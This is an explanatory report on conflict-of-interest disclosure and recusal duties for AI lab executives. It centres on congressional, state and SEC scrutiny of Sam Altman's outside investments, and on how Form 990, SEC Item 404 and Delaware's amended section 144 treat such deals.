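# Conflict-of-interest disclosure and recusal duties for AI lab executives

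## The 2024 letter to OpenAI and the inquiries that followed

Companies that build large AI models buy enormous quantities of chips, electricity and text, and some of their executives own shares in the suppliers. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has faced several official inquiries about such conflicts. In August 2024, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether he had been required to sell holdings or recuse himself from decisions. A House committee and ten state attorneys general sent their own letters in May 2026.

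A person has a conflict of interest when they must make a decision for an organisation and have a private interest that could sway it, whether or not it does, so a person can have a conflict without doing anything wrong. Disclosure means telling the board, a regulator or the public about the interest, recusal means taking no part in a decision because of it, and divestment means selling the interest or giving it up. Only divestment removes the conflict. A chief executive who discloses a stake in a supplier still holds it and may still negotiate with the supplier. If the executive recuses, others handle the negotiation, but the executive keeps the stake.

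### OpenAI's structure and the removal of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, a corporation without shareholders that must serve a charitable purpose. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 (Wieder, *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*). According to Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, the nonprofit owned and controlled the for-profit entity. The charity's directors could therefore dismiss the head of a business that had taken $13 billion from Microsoft.

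OpenAI's legal structure has changed since then. In May 2025 it wrote to California's attorney general to defend its plan to run the business as a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's direction (OpenAI, 2025). Such a company can pay shareholders, but its directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the board of the business. A deal that enriches an OpenAI executive at OpenAI's expense is therefore an indirect loss to a charity.

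On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Hundreds of employees demanded his return, and within days he was chief executive again.

The role of Altman's investments in his removal is less clear than some later accounts suggest. The strongest claim comes from the House Oversight Committee (2026), whose chairman, relying on an April 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that the directors asked Altman to step down because they knew so little about his personal investments. According to the same report, they could not work out how he might gain from deals he pursued for OpenAI. OpenAI's published account is vaguer. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed 30,000 documents, interviewed dozens of people and concluded that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal."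 As Gerut noted, the published summary did not explain why trust had broken down. It did list causes that WilmerHale had ruled out: product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers or business partners. Altman's outside investments are not on that list. The summary is therefore consistent with the *Journal*'s account but does not confirm it, and Wieder is probably right to call the conflicts one part of the reason.

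In May 2024 two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in the *Economist* that they stood by Altman's dismissal. Members of the new board replied in the same magazine that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues", according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). Their reply is evidence about the months after his return and does not bear much on what the earlier board knew or could find out.

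After Altman returned, OpenAI adopted a new conflicts policy and set up an audit committee of directors to review, among other things, potential conflicts of interest involving directors and officers, including Altman. OpenAI released no details of the committee's work. Officials have since questioned the company, mostly to find out what the committee did.

### The letter of 8 August 2024

Members of Congress sent OpenAI many letters in the summer of 2024, most of them on subjects other than conflicts of interest, including the two described here. Current and former employees had publicly complained that the company rushed its safety work and used severance agreements to keep departing staff quiet. On 22 July, five senators sent OpenAI twelve questions (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They asked whether the company would honour a promise to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on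 safety research, whether it would enforce agreements that forbade former staff to criticise it, and how it protected its models from theft. On 1 August, the Republican senator Grassley (2024) wrote to the company about nondisclosure agreements that might stop employees from talking to regulators.

OpenAI answered the five senators on 31 July. According to NDTV, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company would keep to the 20 percent figure over several years and would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. Kwon also described an anonymous hotline for staff, open since March 2024. No reply to Grassley appears to be public.

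Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, wrote a week later. Their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024) is also mainly about whistleblowers. They present Altman's financial interests as a reason whistleblowers matter, because if the person at the top has private stakes in what the company does, employees need a safe way to take concerns above him.

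The two lawmakers took most of their figures from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of June 2024. It put Altman's holdings at $2.8 billion or more and found that a growing number of the startups among them did business with OpenAI. He controlled 7.6 percent of Reddit, the discussion site, which made him its third-largest outside shareholder. When OpenAI announced that it would train its models on Reddit's content, Reddit's shares rose 10.5 percent and his stake gained $69 million. (Those numbers imply a stake of about $657 million before the announcement. The gain was on paper, and it came to roughly 2.5 percent of the $2.8 billion.)

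The lawmakers' other example is Rain AI, an AI chip developer, for which they relied on a December 2023 article from the news site CCN. Altman had personally invested more than $1 million in Rain, and OpenAI signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. A letter of intent is usually not a binding order, but the planned purchase was up to fifty times the size of his investment, and a customer that large can matter more to a young company than any investor.

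Warren and Trahan also connected these deals to safety, writing that Altman's position on both sides of such deals "may strengthen your incentive to release products as quickly as possible", whatever the safety concerns. They did not explain how. Presumably, faster releases would help OpenAI grow and sign bigger deals with its partners, which would raise the value of Altman's shares in them. But the Reddit deal was a licence for data and the Rain deal a plan to buy hardware, and neither was a decision to release anything. The letter also describes releases that allegedly got ahead of safety checks. Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board had approved it, and a former employee called the safety work for a later product "rushed and not very solid". Warren and Trahan connected neither episode to a company in which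 Altman held shares.

Their fifth and last set of questions was about conflicts of interest. They first asked for a copy of the new conflicts policy, then for a list of any audit committee investigations into Altman's conflicts, with a description and the outcome of each. Third, they asked what specific protections OpenAI had against his financial conflicts. As part of that request, they asked the question that matters most for recusal: had the audit committee or anyone else "required you to divest from any of your outside holdings or recuse yourself" from decisions at OpenAI?

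Warren and Trahan wrote that they wanted to learn whether Congress needed to step in against the "misaligned incentives" that Altman's conflicts created, though the earlier bills they cited as their own work all deal with whistleblowers. They did not propose a legal duty to recuse, for Altman or for AI executives in general. They also did not accuse him of breaking an existing duty or suggest that he stay out of safety decisions in particular.

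Question four addresses safety decisions more directly than question five. In it, Warren and Trahan asked for a flowchart of OpenAI's pre-release safety review, showing who makes the decisions, who can veto a product and when someone can overrule the veto. They did not link the two questions, but the flowchart and a list of Altman's recusals could together have shown whether a person with outside stakes had final authority over releases, and whether anyone had ever asked him to give up that authority.

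The two lawmakers asked OpenAI to reply by 22 August 2024. Neither OpenAI nor either lawmaker appears to have published a reply, and it is not known whether the company answered privately.

### The letters of May 2026

Almost two years later, officials again took an interest in Altman's investments, but for different reasons. In the spring of 2026, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, was in court in Oakland, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The trial made some of their private stakes public. On 8 May, during the trial, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman.

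Comer said the committee was looking into whether charitable capital from nonprofits goes into startups to inflate their valuations, benefiting executives who already own shares in them. His main example was Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had invested $375 million in 2021. According to the *Journal*, Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million at a price that would value Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation.

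For existing shareholders, the price of a new investment can matter more than its size. At a $35 billion valuation, $500 million would buy OpenAI about 1.4 percent of the company. But the new price would also set the value of earlier investors' shares, so the purchase could have multiplied the paper value of Altman's own stake. The *Journal* reported that some OpenAI employees stayed out of the internal chat channel about the deal because they feared their messages would end up in court.

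Comer's framing of the issue in terms of charity fits OpenAI only loosely. Musk gave the nonprofit $38 million, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion by early 2024. Any $500 million for Helion would presumably have come almost entirely from investors' money or revenue rather than donations. A stronger concern is that a charity controls the business that would have paid.

Comer demanded a briefing by 22 May 2026 from OpenAI's chief legal officer, or another officer with oversight of the audit committee, on how the company identifies and prevents conflicts. By the same date, he wanted all documents and communications since 2015 about that committee, and all past and present conflicts policies for directors and officers. His requests overlap with Warren and Trahan's and reach further back. His letter does not contain the word "safety" or ask directly, as Warren and Trahan had, whether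 anyone had required Altman to recuse or divest, though the committee's papers would presumably show this.

OpenAI did not immediately respond when Wieder asked for comment. The closest thing to an answer came on 11 May, when Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified in the Musk trial that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his ties to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. Taylor became chairman only when Altman returned, so he too was speaking about the later period. There is no public report that OpenAI gave the briefing or handed over the documents.

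The day after Taylor's testimony, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, wrote to Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets. OpenAI was preparing an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. The West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists the other nine states as West Virginia, Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska and Oklahoma. Montana Public Radio's *Briefs* (2026) also gives Knudsen and nine others, but The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* counted six.

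Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reported that the attorneys general were concerned that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" once OpenAI's shares traded and became part of pooled investment funds. The pension funds would then own part of the company whatever they thought of its chief executive, who, according to the letter, has "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest".

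The attorneys general wanted four things in OpenAI's filings, which Columbia Gorge News sets out:

- the full extent of Altman's investments, direct or indirect, in companies that do business with OpenAI or may do so in future;
- every transaction in which he sought OpenAI's money or custom for a company he had a stake in, and how the board reviewed, approved or rejected it;
- the circumstances of his removal in November 2023, including what the board found about his candour and his failure to disclose outside investments, and what OpenAI has done since to put that right;
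- the arrangements for managing and disclosing his conflicts after the offering.

Nearly all of these items concern disclosure. The second would reveal any recusals, since an account of how the board reviewed a deal ought to say who was present, and the fourth would cover a recusal rule if OpenAI has one. Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, and according to PYMNTS' account of the letter, the attorneys general also treated this as a risk, because his finances then have "only limited alignment" with the company's performance. This runs against the usual intuition that holding a stake creates the conflict. On that view, the problem is the combination of his outside holdings and his lack of a direct stake in OpenAI.

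OpenAI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Law either, and no public reply to the attorneys general has surfaced. The company went ahead with the offering. *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) reported on 8 June that it had filed confidentially, which lets SEC staff review a draft before the public sees it. Outsiders therefore could not use the filing to check the four items. In July, a coalition of OpenAI's critics writing in Fortune (2026) pressed the SEC on much the same issues. They wanted investors to know, before buying, about the conflicts of interest and the tension between returns to shareholders and obligations to a charity.

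### The House inquiry after the November 2026 elections

Comer's inquiry has produced no published findings, and he will not finish it. Democrats won the House on 3 November 2026, and Robert Garcia of California, the senior Democrat on the committee, is to become chairman in January 2027. House Oversight Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Statement After Democrats Secure Majority* (2026) lists his targets as the Trump family, corporate corruption, abuses by the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, and the handling of the Epstein files. It does not name OpenAI as a target.

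Garcia's first formal step followed the same plan. On 18 November he sent letters telling people to preserve documents for coming investigations into the four subjects announced in House Oversight Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Launches Document Preservation Letters* (2026). NPR's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026) described the recipients as allies and relatives of President Trump. The heading "corporate corruption" is broad enough to include OpenAI, and Garcia knows about the matter because Comer copied him on the May letter. But Comer's letter was a request, not a subpoena, and nothing obliges a new chairman to pursue it.

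## Disclosure: what executives must reveal, and to whom

In their letters, the officials mostly asked for disclosure, and what disclosure can achieve depends on who receives it. Directors who know about an executive's stake can refuse a deal, change its terms or keep the executive out of the talks before anyone signs. A regulator usually learns later, but can demand documents and impose penalties. The public can do neither, though investors can decline to buy the shares, and reporters and employees can compare the disclosure with what they see.

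### The board and the OpenAI Startup Fund

Directors can rarely find out independently which private companies an executive owns shares in, so they depend on the executive's own answers. OpenAI and a former director disagree about how well this worked for the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies and, despite its name, was owned by Altman.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, told a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI (Meyer, 2024, *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*). Altman had given up control of the fund in April 2024.

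OpenAI replied that it was "disappointed that Miss Toner continues to revisit these issues" and pointed to the WilmerHale review. The reply, as Meyer quoted it, did not address the fund. Earlier in 2024, the company had told the news site Axios that it put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to start, and that it intended the arrangement to be temporary.

The two accounts are compatible. If Altman controlled the fund but took no profit from it, he could truthfully have told the directors that he had no financial interest and still not told them that he controlled it, which they needed to know. Whoever controls a fund decides which startups get its money, and may own shares in some of them or in their competitors. A board that asks its executives only about financial interests could miss this kind of conflict.

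### Conflict questions on the nonprofit tax return

Larger American charities file an annual return called Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and anyone can read it. Several parts of the form contain questions about conflicts of interest, and the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) explain them.

On line 12 of Part VI of Form 990, the IRS asks whether a charity has a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether its directors, officers and key employees must disclose their interests every year, and whether it regularly monitors and enforces compliance. A charity that answers yes to the last question must describe its methods in Schedule O, including any restrictions on people with a conflict, such as barring them from the board's deliberations. The charity must answer these questions, but federal tax law does not generally require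 it to have such a policy.

Line 2 of Part VI covers ties among insiders. Two directors have a reportable business relationship if, for example, one does more than $10,000 of business with the other outside the ordinary course, or if each is a director, an officer or an owner of more than 10 percent of the same company. An executive's stake in a supplier does not count here unless another insider is involved.

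Line 28 of Part IV is the most relevant to the concerns about Altman. The charity uses it to report whether it did business with an insider, an insider's relative or a company that insiders control. Insiders count as controlling a corporation if they and their relatives together hold more than 35 percent of the votes.

A charity that answers yes on line 28 gives the details in Schedule L. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule L (Form 990)* (2023), it must generally report the dealings if it and the insider's company exchanged more than $100,000 in total during the year. It must also report a single transaction if the payments exceeded the larger of $10,000 or 1 percent of the charity's revenue. In one of the IRS's examples, a charity pays $150,000 to a law firm where a director's child works. The charity must report the payments if the child is a partner with 36 percent of the profits,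 but not if the child is a junior employee.

### OpenAI's return for 2024

Altman signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which bears the date 17 November 2025. It covers the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation answered yes to all three questions on line 12, no on line 2 and no to every part of line 28. (It lists Greg Brockman only as a former director and president. Line 2 covers current insiders, so any business ties between him and Altman fall outside it.)

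In Schedule O of its tax return, the foundation stated that directors and officers must disclose potential conflicts, and that each year they confirm their compliance with the policy and complete a disclosure form. The audit committee oversees this process. The foundation did not mention any restrictions on people with a conflict, although the IRS asks filers to explain them. According to GeekWire, Altman testified in May 2026 that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion, the fusion company, so some practice of recusal presumably exists. The return does not show whether the policy required him to do so.

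Altman also confirmed in court that he owned roughly a third of Helion, which signed an agreement with OpenAI in 2024. The IRS's rules allow at least three explanations for the "no" on line 28, which may seem inconsistent with these facts.

The foundation was most likely not a party to the deal with Helion. The IRS generally does not let a charity combine its affairs with those of separate companies in one return. The foundation reported revenue of $691,271 for a year in which OpenAI's business took in billions, and it listed twelve related partnerships and corporations in a separate schedule. One of these probably signed the agreement, in which case the foundation had no transaction of its own to report.

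Altman's stake in Helion also appears to fall below the IRS's threshold for control, which is more than 35 percent of the votes. The stake was worth about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025, or about 31 percent of the company at the $5.4 billion valuation given in Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). This explanation is less certain, because votes do not always match value and other insiders' shares would also count toward the threshold.

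Schedule L covers payments made during the year. Altman testified that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion, and that the 2024 agreement gave it the opportunity to do so later. If OpenAI paid Helion nothing in 2024, line 28 would not have applied even if the foundation had signed the agreement itself and Altman had owned all of Helion.

Nothing public suggests that the return is false. But a person could read all of it without learning that Helion exists.

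Altman chaired Helion's board at the time, which makes no difference under the current test but might have under an older one. In the IRS's *2008 Form 990 Tips and FAQs* (2009), a bank counted as an interested party just because its president sat on the charity's board. The general list in the 2023 instructions omits that test, as does the IRS draft for 2024.

Deals made by subsidiaries affect one part of the form, the count of independent directors. The charity must leave out anyone whose dealings with a related company would have been reportable if that company had filed Schedule L. The foundation counted eight of its nine directors as independent. Altman could not have been one of the eight because a related company pays his salary, so readers cannot infer anything about his investments from the count.

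The IRS also asks about excess benefits, in which an insider gets more from a charity, "directly or indirectly", than the charity gets in return. It can tax the insider on them. The foundation reported no excess benefits. The question covers only overpayment, so a charity could truthfully report none even if it had paid a fair price to a company in which its chief executive has a large stake.

The conflicts policy is not public. The foundation wrote in Schedule O that it makes no documents available "except as required by law", and federal tax law does not generally require a charity to publish its conflicts policy. RightsTech's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024), citing WIRED, says that OpenAI had promised in its tax filings since its founding to let any member of the public see its conflict rules. When WIRED asked for them in late 2023, OpenAI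 replied that its policy had changed. Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the change happened in 2022. Warren and Trahan asked for the new conflicts policy in 2024, after OpenAI had dropped its promise of public access.

### The stakes shown in court

The fullest public list of Altman's relevant holdings comes from Musk's lawsuit. On 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer showed the court a document listing Altman's interests in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, and what each interest was worth at the end of 2025. Reuters published figures for four of them and, citing *Forbes*, put his fortune at $4 billion.

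| Company | Business | Value of Altman's stake | Share of a $4 billion fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | Fusion power | about $1.65 billion | 41% |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million | 16% |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | 6% |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million | 0.08% |

The list also included Lattice (staff management software), Humane (AI devices), Software Applications (AI software) and Formation Bio (drugs). Altman had sold his Reddit shares by the end of 2025.

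Conflict rules usually apply only to a material interest, a stake large enough that it could reasonably be expected to affect the holder's judgment. Altman would gain about $1.65 billion if Helion doubled in value, but only $3.2 million, less than a thousandth of his fortune, if Cerebras did. Cerebras has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, while Helion had sold it nothing, so a board that ranked these conflicts by contract size would put Cerebras far ahead of Helion. But what matters for a conflict of interest is the likely effect on Altman's judgment, and by that measure Cerebras would come last of the four.

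These percentages are rough. The fortune is an estimate, and Helion has no revenue, so its value depends on what investors will pay for its shares.

The list is also limited to companies that had already dealt with OpenAI. GeekWire, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in the summer of 2025 Altman approached the rocket maker Stoke Space about working with OpenAI on data centres in space. His family office had invested in Stoke. A board has to know about a stake like that before the talks begin if it is to manage the conflict.

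### The rule for public companies

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose more. Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for company filings, requires it to describe any transaction above $120,000, including proposed ones, in which a related person has a direct or indirect material interest. Related persons are mainly directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5 percent of the shares, and their immediate families. The company must name the person, explain the interest and give the amounts. A company going public must generally cover the previous three years.

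Item 404 also requires the company to describe its policy for reviewing and approving related-party transactions, including who applies it and by what standard. The company must also identify any reported deal that did not go through the required review.

For OpenAI, the biggest difference from Form 990 is that the business selling shares, rather than the charity above it, would make the disclosures. The business would probably have to describe its dealings with Helion if they exceed $120,000.

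OpenAI might not have to describe most of the other deals. Under an exemption in Item 404, a person has no indirect material interest in a deal if their only ties to the other company are a seat on its board and a stake of less than 10 percent, counting the stakes of all related persons together. Altman's $633 million stake in Stripe is below 10 percent because Stripe is worth many times $6.33 billion. His stake in Cerebras is far smaller, and he controlled only 7.6 percent of Reddit in 2024. Unless other OpenAI insiders or large shareholders bring the totals to 10 percent, the company could leave out all three deals.

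The exemption leaves a serious gap because it is based on how much of the supplier an executive owns, when the temptation to favor the supplier depends more on how much of the executive's wealth is invested in it. Altman's shares in Stripe, for example, make up about a sixth of his estimated fortune. Because of the exemption, Item 404 would not give the ten attorneys general the full list of investments they asked for.

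None of these disclosure rules apply to a company that stays private. It does not have to publish its conflicts policy, its executives' outside holdings, its deals with companies they own or the board's votes on those deals. Investors may negotiate a right to some of this information, but the public has no right to it. OpenAI confidentially filed a draft registration statement in June 2026, which does not appear to be public yet. The company must publish it at least 15 days before marketing the shares to investors.

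*Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes the company as a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes. That status excuses a company from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors, but not from Item 404.

The contracts that Anthropic filed with the statement show a different kind of conflict from Altman's. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom among the 33 exhibits. Companies that sell Anthropic computing power also lend it money or buy its shares. Broadcom, for example, has committed to accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes in place of cash rent for chips. A supplier that owns more than 5 percent of the shares is itself a related person, regardless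 of what the executives own.

Large parts of these contracts are blacked out. The SEC lets a company withhold terms that are not material and that the company treats as confidential. Anthropic withheld chip prices and the revenue targets attached to Google's funding. Outsiders can see that an investor is also a supplier, but they cannot easily judge whether Anthropic is getting a fair price.

Two other exhibits give Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the right to vote shares that belong to two charities. As with the Startup Fund, he has control but does not own the money, so a list of his personal wealth would not show that control.

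### How disclosure affects the person who discloses

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person with the conflict, sometimes for the worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had a closer look. The researchers paid the volunteers for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the volunteers' accuracy too, but paid others more when the volunteers guessed high, and told only some of the volunteers about this second arrangement.

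Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Volunteers who knew about the conflict did discount the advice, but not by enough. The volunteers' own estimates averaged about $14, $17 and $18, so those who were told of the conflict guessed higher than those who weren't. The researchers suggested that advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once the volunteers had been warned, and may also have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected.

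A company's board is in a stronger position than these volunteers because it can commission an independent valuation, find another supplier or dismiss the adviser. The experiment is most relevant when directors learn of a conflict but still rely on the conflicted person's advice. Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. Even directors who knew exactly what he owned would have had to guess how much to discount his opinion.

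The advisers in the 2005 experiment could not avoid their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept one, and found that those who faced disclosure, whether mandatory or voluntary, more often declined so that they had nothing to disclose.

The finding gives reason to hope that disclosure duties can discourage executives from making new investments that create conflicts. Altman was already running OpenAI when he invested in Helion in 2021, and having to report the purchase to the board or the public might have made him hesitate. By the time the two companies were negotiating, he already owned the shares, so disclosure could no longer deter the purchase.

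## Recusal: what stepping aside from a decision requires

A board that knows an executive owns shares in a supplier can keep the executive out of the decision to buy from it. How well this recusal works depends on which parts of the decision the executive sits out. A large purchase usually has five stages: proposing it, briefing the directors, negotiating the terms, holding the board vote, and carrying out the contract. An executive who leaves the room only for the vote may already have picked the supplier, briefed the board and settled the price.

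Recusal matters more at some stages than at others. Letting an executive with a conflict propose a supplier carries less risk, because a proposal binds nobody and someone who knows an industry well enough to invest in it may know a good supplier. Letting that executive brief the directors or negotiate the contract is more dangerous, because the directors can't easily tell what a neutral person would have told them or what price a tougher negotiator would have got. The stage after signing is easy to forget, but someone must still decide whether the supplier has delivered, whether to renew and whether to sue.

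### The duty of loyalty and Delaware's section 144

Directors and officers owe their corporation a duty of loyalty, which requires putting its interest before their own, and a duty of care, which concerns how well they inform themselves and deliberate. A deal between the corporation and an executive's other company raises doubt about the executive's loyalty, but courts have generally let such deals stand if informed people with no stake were free to refuse them. Delaware, where OpenAI's business is incorporated, wrote that approach into section 144 of its corporation law in 1967, according to a casebook on H2O, an open platform for legal textbooks.

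For decades the section had fairly little effect. Haynes Boone's *Delaware's Corporate Law Reform* explains that proper approval stopped a court from voiding a deal solely because an insider had an interest in it, but did not protect the insider from liability. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) changed that in March 2025. Now, if a deal meets the conditions for a "safe harbour", a court can neither grant remedies such as unwinding it nor award damages against directors or officers because of the conflict.

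For a deal with a company in which an executive has a stake, approval by directors works like this:

1. Every member of the board, or of the committee that decides, knows the material facts about the executive's interest and about the deal. Those facts include any part the executive played in initiating, negotiating or approving it.
2. If most of the directors have conflicts of their own, the board passes the matter to a committee of at least two directors whom it has found to be disinterested.
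3. A majority of the disinterested directors on the board or committee vote for the deal.
4. The board or committee acts in good faith and without gross negligence.

A disinterested director is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. Whether an interest or relationship is material depends on its likely effect on the director's judgment. A deal can also qualify if disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed, uncoerced vote, or if it is fair to the corporation and its shareholders.

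None of these steps requires the executive to leave the room. The amended section expressly allows for an executive who attended the meeting or helped initiate and negotiate the deal, if the directors knew about this involvement. In Delaware, then, recusal is one way to run a careful process, but a board can get the same legal protection without it.

### How the courts have treated the amendments

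The amendments also cover deals made before they took effect, except in lawsuits already pending on 17 February 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025). The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway* in February 2026. It rejected the objections that the legislature had unlawfully stripped the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, of its powers and that the legislature had wiped out claims people already held, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21*.

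Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* (2026) summarises a further protection for listed companies, which the Court of Chancery applied in June 2026. If the board has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, a plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. OpenAI's directors would gain that protection only after the company listed its shares.

The first ruling on whether a deal qualified for the safe harbour, *Dodiya v. Franklin* (August 2026), involved a failed recusal. Vice Chancellor Lori Will considered a shareholder's complaint about the sale of Whole Earth Brands, a maker of plant-based sweeteners. Its chief executive, Michael Franklin, had allegedly sent confidential documents to his father's investment firm. One of them valued the company at $9.73 a share when the market price was $3.84. His father's firm later offered $4.00.

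Michael Franklin, a chief executive whose father's company bid in the sale, recused himself and left the meeting. He then refused to sign a promise not to seek or share confidential information about the sale. He resigned as chief executive but stayed on the board, which sent him a packet that included papers from the committee handling the bid. A week later he sat through that committee's report on the bid. His father's company eventually paid $4.875 a share.

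At that stage of the case, Will had to accept the allegations as true, and she found that the board could have been grossly negligent. The directors therefore could not use the safe harbour to end the lawsuit. The shareholders' vote didn't help them either, because the company had told shareholders that Michael Franklin received no information about the process. She added that a conflicted director's role in negotiations would not by itself defeat the safe harbour, but it could if the director used that role to pass secrets to a favoured bidder and the board failed to prevent this.

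A board that relies on recusal therefore has to control documents and briefings as well as attendance. But directors who do this badly risk little of their own money. Will dismissed the claims against all five outside directors because the company's charter shielded them from damages for carelessness and the complaint did not allege bad faith. She also treated one of them as disinterested, although he had earned more than $12 million at the executive chairman's previous company, in a job that ended ten years before the merger. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) notes that earlier Delaware decisions might have supported the opposite finding.

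### The procedure for charities

Section 4958 of the US tax code, which taxes insiders on excess benefits from a charity, comes with a stricter but optional procedure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the IRS presumes that an insider's pay is reasonable, or that a transfer of property is at fair value, if people with no conflict approve the arrangement in advance, rely on suitable data about comparable deals, and record their reasons at the time. The IRS can then challenge the arrangement only with enough evidence to outweigh that data.

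Under this procedure, a board member with a conflict may meet with the others only to answer questions, and must be absent for the debate and the vote. The records must show who was present, who voted, what data they used, and anything the conflicted member did. The charity must prepare these records before the next meeting or within 60 days of the final action, whichever is later. Whole Earth's committee would not have met the record-keeping requirement, since it kept minutes for only two of its twenty meetings.

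Under the regulation, people also have a conflict if the person who benefits directs their work or approves their pay. A chief executive's subordinates therefore cannot approve a deal that benefits the chief executive.

The procedure doesn't cover who proposes or negotiates a deal, and it may not apply to OpenAI's dealings with Sam Altman's companies, because those were contracts between a business and its suppliers rather than payments by a charity to Altman. It is still a useful benchmark because it lets directors learn what a conflicted person knows, then deliberate and decide without that person present.

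### Helion, Reddit and Cerebras

Altman's May 2026 testimony, as Reuters and GeekWire reported it, is the fullest public account of how OpenAI has handled his conflicts of interest. It partly answers the question Warren and Trahan asked in 2024, but it doesn't show whether anyone required him to recuse himself. The table sets out his account by stage.

| Stage | Helion, 2024 power agreement | Reddit, 2024 content deal |
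|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Altman asked the board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion | The deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action |
| Informing the board | He vouched for it as a good deal | The board wanted him involved because he had the most context |
| Negotiating | He was "recused from it on both sides" | He took part, with "other people in the room" |
| Voting | He stayed out of "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms" | The board was to approve any final terms |
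| Carrying out | He did not sign the agreement | No public account |

Altman chaired Helion's board at the time, so he owed a duty of loyalty to both companies and had good reason to step aside at both. But by his own definition, his recusal began only after he had suggested and recommended the deal. Delaware law allows this if the directors knew about his stake and his role. The charity procedure is narrower because it only lets an interested person answer questions about a supplier, and vouching for one goes further than that.

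The next Helion proposal also came from Altman. Jin and Clark (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line* that he asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion after Helion had fallen behind on its promises and begun to run short of cash. The proposed investment of about $500 million later drew the House committee's attention. According to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), OpenAI refused to invest but agreed to a deal giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors. Helion has used that deal to attract other investors.

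This may be the second agreement between the companies, from March 2026, which Altman said he knew about but not in detail. He left Helion's board that month, and Helion said he did so to let the companies explore partnerships. Leaving ended his duty to Helion, but he kept his shares.

Altman negotiated the Reddit deal on behalf of OpenAI while he held a large stake in Reddit. He called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", but recusal usually means taking no part. It is more accurate to say that the board approved a deal that a conflicted executive had helped to negotiate, which Delaware law permits.

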